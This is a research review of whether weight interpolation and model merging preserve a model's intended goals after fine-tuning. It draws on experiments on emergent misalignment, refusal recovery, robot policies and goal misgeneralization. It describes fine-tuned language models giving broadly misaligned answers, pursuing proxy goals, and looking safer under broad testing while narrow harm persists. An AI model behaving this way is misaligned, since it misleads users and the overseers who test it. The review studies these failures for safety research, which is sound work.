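Zhou and Rodolà also studied an ability that neither parent had in full. An activation oracle is a language model trained, through an adapter, to answer questions about another model's internal activations. They compared a joint oracle, trained on two tasks, with two oracles trained on one task each. Each oracle had to find a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task none of them had been trained on.

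The joint oracle based on Qwen3-8B found the word 23.7% of the time, while neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5%. Merging the single-task oracles gave between 6.2% and 12.6%, depending on the method. The best merge beat both single-task oracles, as the image mixtures did, but reached only about half the joint oracle's accuracy. On classifying activations, one of the training tasks, it kept 84% of the joint oracle's performance above chance.

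The two parents' weight changes were almost at right angles, so they weren't cancelling each other. The problem was that no weighted combination of them came close to the joint adapter. The best combination reproduced 37% of the joint adapter's weight change, measured by squared size, and choosing separate coefficients for each part of the network raised this only to 40%. The part that the best combination missed did nothing by itself, but adding it back restored the full ability.

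This supports the proposal's requirement that the original model already have the intended goal. Averaging two models that both lack a disposition does not reliably produce it, even when training one model on both tasks together would have.

### Why is the fall so steep?

At α = 0.5, only 1% of the broad misalignment remained. Proportional fading would have left 50%, or 25% if the misalignment depended on joint changes in two layers, as in Lin and colleagues' small network. This may be because the model's scores respond non-linearly to its weights, which would make the simple arithmetic of α* a poor guide.

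Retention can also fall steeply when the underlying scores change smoothly. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives a misaligned answer 30% of the time and the original model gives one 0.1% of the time. The log-odds of a misaligned answer (the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of any other answer) are then −0.85 for the fine-tuned model and −6.91 for the original. If mixing changes the log-odds linearly between those values, retention falls as follows.

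| α | Retention if log-odds change steadily | Measured in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 63% | 78% |
| 0.7 | 22% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 1% |

The example produces most of the steepness without any non-linearity in the scores. It doesn't fully explain the measured curve, which starts more gently and ends more sharply. However, the example's starting rates are invented, and the real ones could make the fit better or worse.

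The secret-word experiment is also consistent with a steady change in log-odds. As Zhou and Rodolà gradually added the missing part of the joint adapter, accuracy rose from 9.7% to 23.7% and stayed within 1.4 percentage points of a straight line. Over that range, a steady change in log-odds would depart from a straight line by little more than one point. The same rule can therefore produce a gentle slope in one experiment and a steep one in another, depending on where the probabilities start and finish.

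The judge's cutoff could steepen the curve further. If mixing raised every answer's alignment score from 25 to 35, crossing the cutoff, the measured misalignment rate would drop from 100% to zero. *An Emergent Mirage* raises the concern that sudden changes in alignment may reflect coarse scoring, and Nadaf's judge used only about ten different alignment scores. Zhou and Rodolà recalculated their results with alignment cutoffs from 20 to 50 and coherence cutoffs from 40 to 60. Between 19 and 22 of the 28 gaps remained significant, and none reversed. This is good evidence that broad misalignment fades before the narrow behaviour whatever the cutoff. It doesn't show whether the cutoff steepens the curve, because every version still had one and the check counted gaps instead of comparing slopes.

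Separate evidence gives some reason to expect non-linearity. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) describes a "safety basin" in the weights of popular open models, and attributes the damage from fine-tuning to the model leaving that basin. The landscape for skills had a very different shape. As the mixing ratio changes, safety behaviour might therefore change abruptly at the basin's edge, while skills change at some other point. But Nadaf produced a steep rise in misalignment without changing the weights, by adding the persona directions to the original model's activations. At five increasing strengths, 0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of answers were misaligned.

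Measuring the probability of misaligned answers directly, without a judge, would help distinguish these explanations and show how much of the disposition remains. In the invented example, the equal mixture misbehaves only 2% of the time, but its log-odds of misbehaving are halfway between those of its parents. A prompt that increased those log-odds by three would raise the rate to about 30%.

### Shrinking the adapter without a partner

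Zhou and Rodolà also ran true interpolation, with no partner, as a control. They report that the effect was in the same direction as with the benign partners, but they give no figures. Their other tests suggest roughly what those figures would be.

One test averaged the misaligned model with an adapter that had random weights, and so had no learned good behaviour to contribute. The paper's labels for the mixing proportion are inconsistent, but the individual results are marked α = 0.75.

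| Misaligned adapter | Broad misalignment retained | Narrow behaviour retained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 38% | 67% |
| Qwen, financial | 87% | 88% |
| Llama, medical | 36% | 56% |
| Llama, financial | 60% | 68% |

Misalignment faded even with a random partner, so the aligned behaviour doesn't have to come from the partner. It can come from the original model's weights, which every mixture contains in full. The financial adapters were harder to dilute, and Qwen's had lost little of either behaviour at this α. An α chosen for one kind of fine-tuning may therefore be too high for another.

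In a second test, without a partner, Zhou and Rodolà kept a random selection of the entries in an adapter's weight change and set the rest to zero. If the remaining entries keep their original size, keeping a random share p has the same average effect on the weights as scaling the whole adapter to α = p, but adds noise. In Qwen, keeping 75% of the entries retained 48% of the broad misalignment and 67% of the narrow behaviour, while keeping 50% retained 1% and 7%. The broad figures are close to the 51% and 1% that remained with a benign partner at α = 0.75 and 0.5, so true interpolation probably follows a similar curve. A larger share of the narrow behaviour than of the broad misalignment again remained, in all 30 comparisons across two models, five values of p and three random selections.

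Keeping only the largest quarter of the entries preserved 74% of Qwen's broad misalignment and 86% of its narrow behaviour, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that misalignment depends on the direction of the weight change, not its size, and that mixing destroys misalignment by changing that direction. The shrink-only control is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because shrinking an adapter doesn't change its direction.

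The comparison of merging methods also suggests that the size of the weight change matters. DARE deletes entries of the weight change at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. In most cases it preserved misalignment at least as well as plain mixing, whereas random deletion in the pruning test was very destructive. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because keeping only the largest quarter of the entries preserved most of the behaviour, even though they must hold less than the full weight change.

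Another method, TIES, trims small weight changes and drops those whose signs conflict between the two models. At α = 0.9, Qwen kept 48% of its broad misalignment and 66% of its narrow behaviour under TIES, compared with 85% of each under plain mixing. Zhou and Rodolà describe such methods as somewhat more selective against broad misalignment. But much of the apparent selectivity of TIES may just be stronger dilution, because plain mixing gave a similar trade-off at α = 0.8, keeping 55% of the broad misalignment and 70% of the narrow behaviour.

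The researchers also tried mixing without rescaling the partner, as most developers would. With a mathematics adapter, the narrow behaviour still outlasted the broad misalignment at all five values of α, but with the retrieval adapter, a 10% share removed both. A strong benign partner can therefore correct a model at a much smaller share than the model's original would need, although it might also remove a skill worth keeping.

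Shrinking the whole weight change uniformly has some effect, but more targeted edits may not. Nadaf took adapters for the same Qwen model and subtracted the part of their weight change that lay along the persona directions. That part made up only 0.3% of the change, and removing it did not selectively reduce broad misalignment.

### What the order of fading means for a goal

The experiment supports the proposal in one important respect, because broad behaviour moved back towards that of the original model before the effects of the narrow training had completely disappeared. In the earlier arithmetic, broad misalignment flips at a higher α than the narrow behaviour does, so a range of mixtures keeps some of the narrow behaviour but little of the broad misalignment.

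That range isn't very useful in practice. Before looking at the gaps, Zhou and Rodolà defined a mixture as useful if the narrow behaviour kept at least half its strength, averaged over the four adapters. This limited α to between 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.7, Qwen's medical adapter still had 37% of its broad misalignment. Reducing that to 10% meant losing almost two-thirds of the narrow behaviour. The trade-off was far better for image models, since an equal mixture of CLIP models kept all the accuracy gained on ImageNet.

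A useful skill might survive averaging better than bad advice did. Training had discouraged harmful answers in the original models, so they probably assigned good advice a much higher probability than bad, and the fine-tuned model needs a large share of the average to overcome that gap. An original model has less of a bias against Wolof or a new programming language, so the test may exaggerate how much skill a developer would have to give up.

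Less encouragingly, the broad behaviour may fade first because it was weaker to begin with. Li and colleagues found that misalignment weakens as prompts get further from the training data. If the fine-tuned model's preference for bad answers is also weaker on distant prompts, mixing in a small share of the original model is enough to reverse it there, while prompts close to the training data need a larger share. Zhou and Rodolà's explanation, which could also be true, is that the narrow behaviour is stored more redundantly in the weights.

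If distance from the fine-tuning data is what matters, a proxy goal would survive averaging best in situations that resemble the narrow fine-tuning, which may be the ones the fine-tuned model was built for. Averaging would then protect the intended goal mainly where fine-tuning had affected it least. For example, a customer-service model that had learned to close tickets quickly might regain its original behaviour in conversations about history or politics but still close tickets too early.

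Part of the gap could also be an artefact of the behaviours' different starting rates. Suppose the narrow behaviour starts at 60% and the broad misalignment at 30%, and mixing lowers the log-odds of both by 2.42, the drop at α = 0.6 in the earlier example. Retention is then about 20% for the narrow behaviour and 12% for the broad misalignment. The measured difference at α = 0.6 was 27 points for Qwen's medical adapter, so this effect would have to be much larger than in the example to explain the whole gap.

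Whatever the cause, general misalignment fades before medical misalignment, which creates a problem for safety testing. With the same starting rates of 60% and 30%, the measured retention at α = 0.6 would leave a model giving misaligned answers to 22% of medical questions but only 3% of general ones. Someone who tested it only on general questions might conclude that it was nearly safe. Zhou and Rodolà warn that merging can make a model look safer than it is, because the narrow harm outlasts the broad misbehaviour that would have drawn attention to it.

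### Would full fine-tuning give the same result?

All these experiments used adapters, and emergent misalignment can depend on that choice. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The instruction-tuned version gave misaligned answers to general questions 3.4% of the time when trained with adapters, but 0.3% of the time with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Training on bad medical advice, however, led to broad misalignment even with full fine-tuning, at about 22%.

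The two methods also changed the weights differently. The insecure-code adapter's changes lay along a misalignment direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter can't learn insecure code as a separate habit, so it draws on a misaligned persona already in the model. If so, scaling down the adapter's changes weakens that persona directly. Full fine-tuning might build a separate habit instead, and the adapter results don't show how that habit would fade.

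Researchers have interpolated the full weights of language models, but for other purposes. Abro and Tahir (2026) did so in *Spectral Unforgetting* to recover abilities that models lost during fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. No one appears to have published a full-weight version of Zhou and Rodolà's experiment or an independent replication of the original.

The most direct missing test is to scale down a misaligned adapter in small steps and report both behaviours at each step. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) ran a similar sweep on adapters trained on Portuguese well-drilling reports, using ten strengths from 0.1 to 1. Turner and colleagues' adapters are already public, so the test would require little beyond generating and judging the answers.

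## Does averaging preserve safety behaviour and general skills after ordinary fine-tuning?

Zhou and Rodolà diluted adapters trained on deliberately bad advice. Most developers fine-tune on harmless data, such as doctors' answers or robot demonstrations, but their models can still lose safety behaviour or general skills. Several groups have tried to reverse those losses by mixing the original model's weights back in.

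The image result sets a high standard for these attempts, because the averaged CLIP model scored higher on shifted images than either of the models it was made from. An averaged model that scores between the two originals is a trade-off, possibly a very good one, but simply averaging their scores would already predict that result.

### Refusing harmful requests

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, ran an experiment on language models that closely resembles the CLIP experiment. They took three safety-trained chat models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and fine-tuned each with adapters on one of four tasks: step-by-step reasoning, medical conversation, programming, or calling software tools. They then interpolated each fine-tuned model with its original, trying α from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the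 mixture that did best on held-out examples of the task. They used no safety data for fine-tuning or for choosing α.

A classifier judged the models' answers to two sets of harmful requests. The table gives Llama's task scores out of 100 and its percentage of harmful answers on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 requests in 11 categories. The fine-tuned and mixed results are averages over three seeds.

| Task | Score: original | Score: fine-tuned | Score: mixture | Harmful: original | Harmful: fine-tuned | Harmful: mixture |
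|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Medical | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Programming | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Tools | 89.8 | 89.9 | 92.7 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

Fine-tuning on harmless medical conversations damaged safety the most, and merging reversed nearly all of the damage without lowering the task score. On the second set, AdvBench, merging cut the medical model's harmful answers from 30.1% to 0.3%. Merging helped less after fine-tuning on reasoning, where nearly half of the increase in harmful answers on HEx-PHI remained.

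The task scores do resemble the image result. Across all three models, the mixture outscored both parents in nine of 12 cases. These included all six reasoning and programming cases, where the tests came from different datasets than the training examples and the margins were 0.4 to 1.4 points, but only three of the six medical and tool cases, where the tests and training examples came from the same sources. This is roughly what we would expect if averaging helps most under distribution shift, although the gains are small.

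Refusal shows no such pattern. In 24 comparisons (12 on each set of requests), the mixture gave fewer harmful answers than both parents only four times, and never by more than about a third of a percentage point. Twice it gave slightly more than both. Llama's mixtures could not improve on the original on AdvBench, because the original gave no harmful answers. Qwen had room to improve on HEx-PHI, where the original gave harmful answers to 9.1% of requests, but its mixtures gave them to between 7.9% and 12.3%. Merging brought refusal back towards the original model's level, so if the original refuses poorly, the mixture probably will too.

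### The choice of α

Farn and colleagues also tried SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. For Llama's medical model, SLERP scored half a point higher on the task than the straight line (57.9 against 57.4) but gave about six times as many harmful answers on HEx-PHI (24.3% against 4.1%). The weights before and after a short adapter run point in almost the same direction, so the arc and the line nearly coincide. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the value of α, which was chosen separately for each method using validation scores.

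Based on the arithmetic of margins, a more cautious rule for trainers who can't test for the failure would be to choose the smallest α that keeps the skill. Farn and colleagues instead chose the α with the highest task score, which worked well with the straight line but could easily have gone wrong. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) uses the largest merging ratio that still preserves the original model's reasoning behaviour. This protects reasoning, but trainers can apply the rule only to behaviours they know to test.

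The overall rate of harmful answers can also hide differences between categories. Before fine-tuning, Llama gave harmful answers in three HEx-PHI categories: malware, political campaigning and privacy violations. After fine-tuning on reasoning or medical data, it gave them in all 11. Merging reduced harmful answers in most categories, but some categories didn't improve at all.

### Refusal is one disposition among many

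A refusal test measures whether the model declines certain requests, not what it is trying to achieve when it agrees to help. There is also evidence that refusal can change separately from much else in the model.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes copying weights from safety-trained models into their unaligned counterparts. Copying the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, recovered at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention layers. Copying a well-chosen subset of the MLP layers balanced safety and usefulness better than copying all of them, and adding more aligned blocks sometimes reduced refusal. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes restoring only refusal, by writing the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights.

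If developers can restore refusal separately, its return is weak evidence about other dispositions. A customer-service model might once again refuse to explain how to make a weapon but still close tickets too early. Interpolation shrinks every weight change, so it should affect more than a targeted repair would, but Farn and colleagues' tests can't show whether it weakened anything like a proxy goal.

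### Adding alignment to a specialist model

Some specialist models never had safety training, so they have no aligned original to return to. MergeAlign, a method from Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, addresses this by adding two weight changes to a pretrained model:

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{pretrained}}+\Delta_{\text{domain}}+\Delta_{\text{alignment}}$$

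MergeAlign adds two changes in full to a pretrained model's weights. One comes from training that model on medicine or finance, and the other from the developer's own instruction and safety training of it. An equal average of the specialist and aligned models would contain only half of each change. Performance fell when Thakkar and colleagues reduced either change.

They tested the method on versions of Llama-3-8B. The table gives the medical results, in per cent, for the method and for a SLERP mixture of the specialist and the aligned model. BeaverTails and the red-team set are collections of prompts that tend to draw out unsafe answers.

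| Model | Medical benchmarks | Safe answers, BeaverTails | Safe answers, red-team set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 51.6 | 70.9 | 22.6 |
| Medical specialist | 61.4 | 67.8 | 29.7 |
| General aligned model | 58.1 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| SLERP mixture | 62.2 | 95.5 | 92.3 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7 | 98.3 |

MergeAlign comes close to the better parent on every measure but exceeds both only on BeaverTails, by 0.4 points, where scores are already close to the maximum. The SLERP mixture and two other mixtures with different proportions beat both parents on medical knowledge. In finance, the best of the three scored 74.3, just below the specialist's 74.5. The clearest gain over both parents is again in knowledge rather than safety.

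With Qwen2.5 models, the method made a programming model safer with little loss of skill, but it made a mathematics model worse at mathematics and less safe. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is very sensitive to changes in the weights.

MergeAlign is a poor analogy for protecting a goal from a proxy, because it keeps the full weight change from domain training. If that training had taught a proxy, that change would still compete with the alignment update. As in the alignment-tax experiments, the safety behaviour comes from extra training, so MergeAlign's success shows that two sets of learned behaviour can coexist, not that returning to an original model preserves what it had.

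### A test that needs both parents

The largest gain over both parent models comes from NatureLM-audio, which identifies animals by their sounds. It is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned with an adapter for about two million steps on audio and text. Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models*, found that it gave the right common or scientific name 60% to 80% of the time when asked for one of them. When they asked for both names in one prompt, accuracy fell to 6% on a set of marine mammals and 12% on a set of birds. The model often gave only one name or added an unrelated description of the animal's behaviour.

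Scaling the adapter down to α ≈ 0.7 raised accuracy on the combined prompt to 45% and 63%. Accuracy dropped sharply when α was below 0.5, as the model lost its knowledge of sounds. The method also helped with species from families that were absent from training. Given 40 names to choose from, the fine-tuned model had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.09, and the mixture scored 0.28.

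The mixture's accuracy on the ordinary one-name questions fell steadily as α fell, so it did not know more about animals than the fine-tuned model. In a simpler test with only two species, the model at high α rarely confused them but often gave an answer that wasn't on the list. These invalid answers disappeared as α fell, and performance was best at an α of about 0.4. The mixture combined the fine-tuned model's knowledge with the original model's ability to follow an unfamiliar instruction.

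A merged model can therefore beat both of the models it was made from without correcting any mistake they share, because it only has to keep enough of one ability from each. CLIP's result was stronger, since the original and fine-tuned models could each do the whole task and the merged model still did it better. The same kind of success can also look different depending on how researchers score it. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) merges a clinical model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measures clinical knowledge and instruction following separately, so success appears as a good compromise between two scores.

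This is encouraging for the proposal, which also requires combining two things, a new skill and an old goal. But NatureLM-audio had become rigid about the form of its prompts. It wasn't competently pursuing a different aim, so the experiment doesn't show how averaging would affect a proxy goal.

### Robots in unfamiliar scenes

Robot policies are closer to agents with goals, because they act over many steps to achieve an outcome. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when developers teach such a model a new task from a few demonstrations.

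The researchers gave a real robot arm about 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard and about 100 of putting a plate in a dish rack, each in a single setting. In simulation, they used about 45 demonstrations for each of three tasks: putting a pot on a stove, mugs on plates, and groceries in a basket. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the robot the task in the original setting but weakened its other skills, and performance fell when the objects, background or camera angle changed.

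Yadav and colleagues then interpolated between the fine-tuned policy and the original policy from before fine-tuning. They chose α using one unfamiliar scene and tested the result on two others. On the real robot, the standard methods scored 70% to 80% in the familiar setting but averaged only 30% to 50% in the test scenes. The interpolated policies scored more than 60% with the plates and close to 80% with the whiteboard, better than both the original and the fine-tuned policies. They also did about as well as the original policy in 44 trials of other tasks.

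This is the closest match to the image classification result in another domain, but the tests were small. Each score for a new task on the real robot comes from ten trials with partial credit. Picking up the eraser earns 0.2, reaching the board earns 0.4, and erasing at least 90% of the text earns full marks.

The best α depended on the task and the original policy. On the real robot, equal mixtures worked best in three of four cases and α = 0.75 in the fourth. In simulation, the best values were between 0.7 and 0.9. Mixtures too close to the original almost never succeeded there, because they retained too little of what fine-tuning had taught. Mixing only the language-model part and leaving the vision and movement parts fully fine-tuned worked about as well as mixing everything.

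Yadav and colleagues also repeated the plate experiment with policies pretrained on 20,000 episodes, on about 76,000, and on those 76,000 plus a much larger private collection. The more pretraining data the policy had, the more merging helped in unfamiliar scenes, while results in the familiar setting hardly differed. They also attribute the smaller gains in simulation to limited pretraining, since the original policy there had learned only 117 tasks.

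They also found that the weights followed a curved path during fine-tuning. The mixtures lay on the straight line between the path's two ends, well away from the path itself. In this case, then, the mixtures weren't simply earlier checkpoints, which is what *The Thinking Spectrum* proposes they are for reasoning models. Lowering α may not necessarily undo a robot's training in reverse order.

### When no single α works

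Many robot policies start as vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, but robot training largely destroys that ability. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tried to restore it by merging PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, with π0-FAST, a robot policy built from it. The table gives accuracy on questions about images and mean success on three sets of simulated robot tasks, both in per cent.

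| Model | Questions about images | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (PaliGemma) | 53.8 | 0 |
| α = 0.3 | 32.4 | 0 |
| α = 0.5 | 21.7 | 0 |
| α = 0.7 | 15.3 | 0 |
| α = 0.9 | 9.0 | 11.7 |
| α = 1 (π0-FAST) | 9.9 | 80.0 |
| A separate coefficient for each component | 28.9 | 71.4 |

No tested value of α kept both the robot's skill and its ability to answer questions. At 0.9, the robot had lost most of the skill and recovered none of the question-answering ability.

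The closeness account probably explains the contrast with Yadav and colleagues. They started from a policy that could already control a robot and fine-tuned it for as few as 500 steps. PaliGemma can't control a robot, and turning it into a policy that can takes extensive training. The cosine similarity between the two models' weights was about 0.80 to 0.85 in the earliest layers and fell to between 0.65 and 0.70 in the deepest. When weights are this far apart, averaging them may have little in common with averaging the models' outputs.

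Aissi and colleagues got much better results by splitting each layer's weight change into components, ordered from strongest to weakest, and learning how much of each to keep. When they learned only a single coefficient per layer for π0.5, a newer robot policy, the merged policy recovered much of the language ability but succeeded at only 3% to 6% of robot tasks. Learning a separate coefficient for each component raised success to between 88% and 93%, about the same as the unmerged policy, and brought accuracy on image questions from 8.2% to 48.7%.

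Their explanation is that the damage to language is concentrated in a few strong components of the weight change, while the robot's skill is spread across many weak ones. The learned coefficients were close to zero for the strongest components and rose to about 0.8 among the weaker ones. A single α, even one for each layer, has to shrink the strong and weak components together.

Like MonoSoup, this method might help against a proxy that lies in different directions from the skill. But the researchers fitted its coefficients on 5,000 examples of robot actions and 5,000 image captions, which covered both behaviours they wanted to keep. To use it against a proxy, trainers would need examples that separate the proxy from the intended goal, and they could train on those directly, as Langosco and colleagues did.

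### Lack of skill or the wrong aim?

A robot that fails to wipe an unfamiliar whiteboard may be trying to wipe it but lack the skill, or it may be competently doing a different task. It is hard to tell which from Yadav and colleagues' results, because their new-task tests changed the scene but kept the instruction from training. For example, one of their mixtures picked up the eraser and dropped it on the board without wiping, which could fit either explanation.

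Even a high success rate can tell us little about what a policy is aiming to do. *LangForce* (2026) reports training a robot policy with its instructions hidden. The policy succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that could read the instructions. The policy could usually infer the task from the scene alone, so ordinary success rates barely tested whether the robot was following instructions.

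A better test keeps a familiar scene and changes the instruction. Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the term "instruction blindness" for robots that have learned to pick up cream cheese in a particular scene and still pick it up when told to fetch the butter. This looks much like goal misgeneralization, since the robot carries out the old task competently and the original vision-language model could tell the two objects apart. *APT* (2026) reports a similar failure in π0.5, which recovered when tested on a new layout but stayed near zero when given a new instruction.

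Zhang and Bisk also partly separate aim from skill by measuring the grounding rate, which records whether the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, even if it fails to grasp it. In some of their real-world tests, the fine-tuned robot reached for the right object but couldn't pick it up. An ordinary success rate would count that the same as reaching for the wrong object. Touching the right object is evidence only about the robot's immediate target, not about a goal it would pursue in all situations.

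One study tested a form of weight averaging that combines snapshots from a single fine-tuning run. Without averaging, a robot fine-tuned at a low learning rate succeeded at about 95% of its training tasks but only 35.6% of tasks with changed instructions on one benchmark. With averaging, the 35.6% fell to 34.6%. On two other benchmarks, averaging raised one score by about two points and lowered the other by about the same amount. The variance account predicts little benefit if every snapshot has learned the same shortcut. A training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss did better, scoring 42.2% on the first benchmark.

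The snapshot average doesn't include the original policy, so it doesn't test the proposal. Zhang and Bisk suggest combining their training method with parameter merging but didn't try it. A much closer test of whether an aim survives would be to run Yadav and colleagues' mixtures on familiar scenes with changed instructions and record which object the gripper touches at each α.

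## Does staying close to the original model favour the intended goal?

Using interpolation to protect a goal assumes that a model that stays closer to the original keeps more of what its trainers wanted. Research on emergent misalignment gives a reason to doubt this, because the smallest change that fits narrow training data may do the broadest damage.

### When the smallest change is the broad one

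A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or about everything. Soligo and colleagues compared these two solutions in 2026. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of that work, the general solution is more stable and needs a smaller weight change, measured by its norm (length). A penalty for drifting from the original model suppresses the general misalignment, but a little further training without the penalty brings it back.

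A linear example shows how the broad solution can be the shorter one. Suppose a weight change has one part, u, that affects advice on every topic and another, v, that affects only medical advice. The change pushes the model towards bad advice by 2u + v on medical prompts and by 2u on all other prompts. Training requires a push of 10 on medical prompts.

| | u | v | Length of change | Push on medical prompts | Push on other prompts |
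|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest change | 4 | 2 | 4.5 | 10 | 8 |
| Medical-only change | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The medical-only change is more than twice as long because it does not use u, which has more effect per unit of weight. Gradient descent from the original weights would find the shortest change here even without an explicit penalty on length.

The example assumes that medical prompts and other prompts have similar activations inside the model. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence for this. The more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning tended to shift both sets of activations.

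Broad effects may also begin very close to the original model. Nadaf calculated the first weight update from training on insecure code and compared it with the first update from training on the same code presented as teaching material. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the insecure-code update moved the model further towards misaligned answers. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect that the two updates shared, and ordinary chat data had a larger effect than insecure code. Most of the measured effect is therefore not specific to bad training data.

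### Shrinking a change is not the same as choosing one

Soligo and colleagues' result is a good reason not to rely on keeping changes small during training, when the model could still learn either solution. Interpolation happens after training. It multiplies the learned change by α and can't replace a medical-only change with a general one.

In the linear example, scaling the shortest change by α pushes the model towards bad advice by 10α on medical prompts and 8α on others. If the original model prefers good advice by a margin of 6 on every topic, the mixture gives bad medical advice once α exceeds 0.6 and bad general advice once it exceeds 0.75. Between those values, it has the narrow behaviour without the broad one, as Zhou and Rodolà's mixtures partly did. But if the original model's margin on other topics is only 4, general advice goes bad at 0.5, before medical advice does, so no α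 gives the narrow behaviour alone. The medical-only change would still do so at any α above 0.6.

Emergent misalignment also differs from goal misgeneralization in that its training data conflict with the original model's disposition. An aligned model doesn't slip security flaws into code, so training on insecure code has to override that disposition. In goal misgeneralization, the proxy goal by definition scores no better in training than the intended goal. If the original model already has the intended goal, that goal fits the training data, and the smallest change that teaches the new skill might leave it intact. A preference for small changes would then favour the intended goal.

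Staying close to the original model might instead favour a proxy goal. If "go right" is the easiest way to get good at a new set of levels, the smallest change to the model that produces the skill is one that teaches it to go right. Experiments on emergent misalignment can't show whether staying close more often favours the intended goal or a proxy, because they use training data that doesn't fit the model's original disposition.

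### Close in weights or close in outputs?

Distance between weights may be the wrong measure of closeness. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained a robot policy to pick up a can. At the same level of success on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less than models trained to imitate given answers.

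The size of the weight change did not consistently predict forgetting. KL divergence, which measures how far one model's output probabilities are from another's, predicted it much better. The divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also constructed correct training labels that kept this divergence as low as possible. A network trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that the divergence matters more than the training method. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets.

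These results are about skills, and the measure can miss a change in goals. On levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that goes right make much the same moves, so the divergence on the training task could be close to zero whichever goal fine-tuning left in place.

### Restraining the training itself

Kaczér and colleagues tested five ways of preventing emergent misalignment during fine-tuning:

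- An output penalty adds the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the training examples, to the training loss.
- A feature penalty, called LDIFS, does the same with the distance between the two models' internal activations.
- Interleaving mixes ordinary instruction-following examples into the training data.
- Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights don't have to move that way to fit the data. Trainers then remove the direction.
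- Inoculation prompting follows the same logic, but with a system prompt that tells the model to be evil.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on four datasets: insecure code, bad legal advice, bad medical advice and bad security advice. The table gives the misalignment rate averaged over the four datasets. It also gives accuracy on two harmless tasks, which were arithmetic with swapped operator meanings and questions in Faroese. All figures are percentages from single runs.

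| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, training domain | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.6 |
| Output penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0 | 44.6 |
| Feature penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 39.2 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 38.2 | 40.9 |
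| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 38.5 | 40.3 |

Misbehaviour in the training domain stands in for the skill being taught here, so a good method lowers misalignment on general questions and changes nothing else. Interleaving came closest to this. The selected examples, which excluded refusals, were those that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did. They added only 5% to the training data.

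The two penalties for moving away from the original model did less well. The output penalty prevented most of the broad misalignment, but it also roughly halved the narrow behaviour and kept the model from learning anything about the swapped operators. This is unsurprising, since the penalty applies to the same examples the model is supposed to learn from. The feature penalty had almost no effect at any strength tried, though the strengths may all have been too low.

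In a separate test with reinforcement learning, ordinary training raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics from 66% to 91%, but accuracy fell to 38% with strong preventive steering. Interleaving did no harm in this test.

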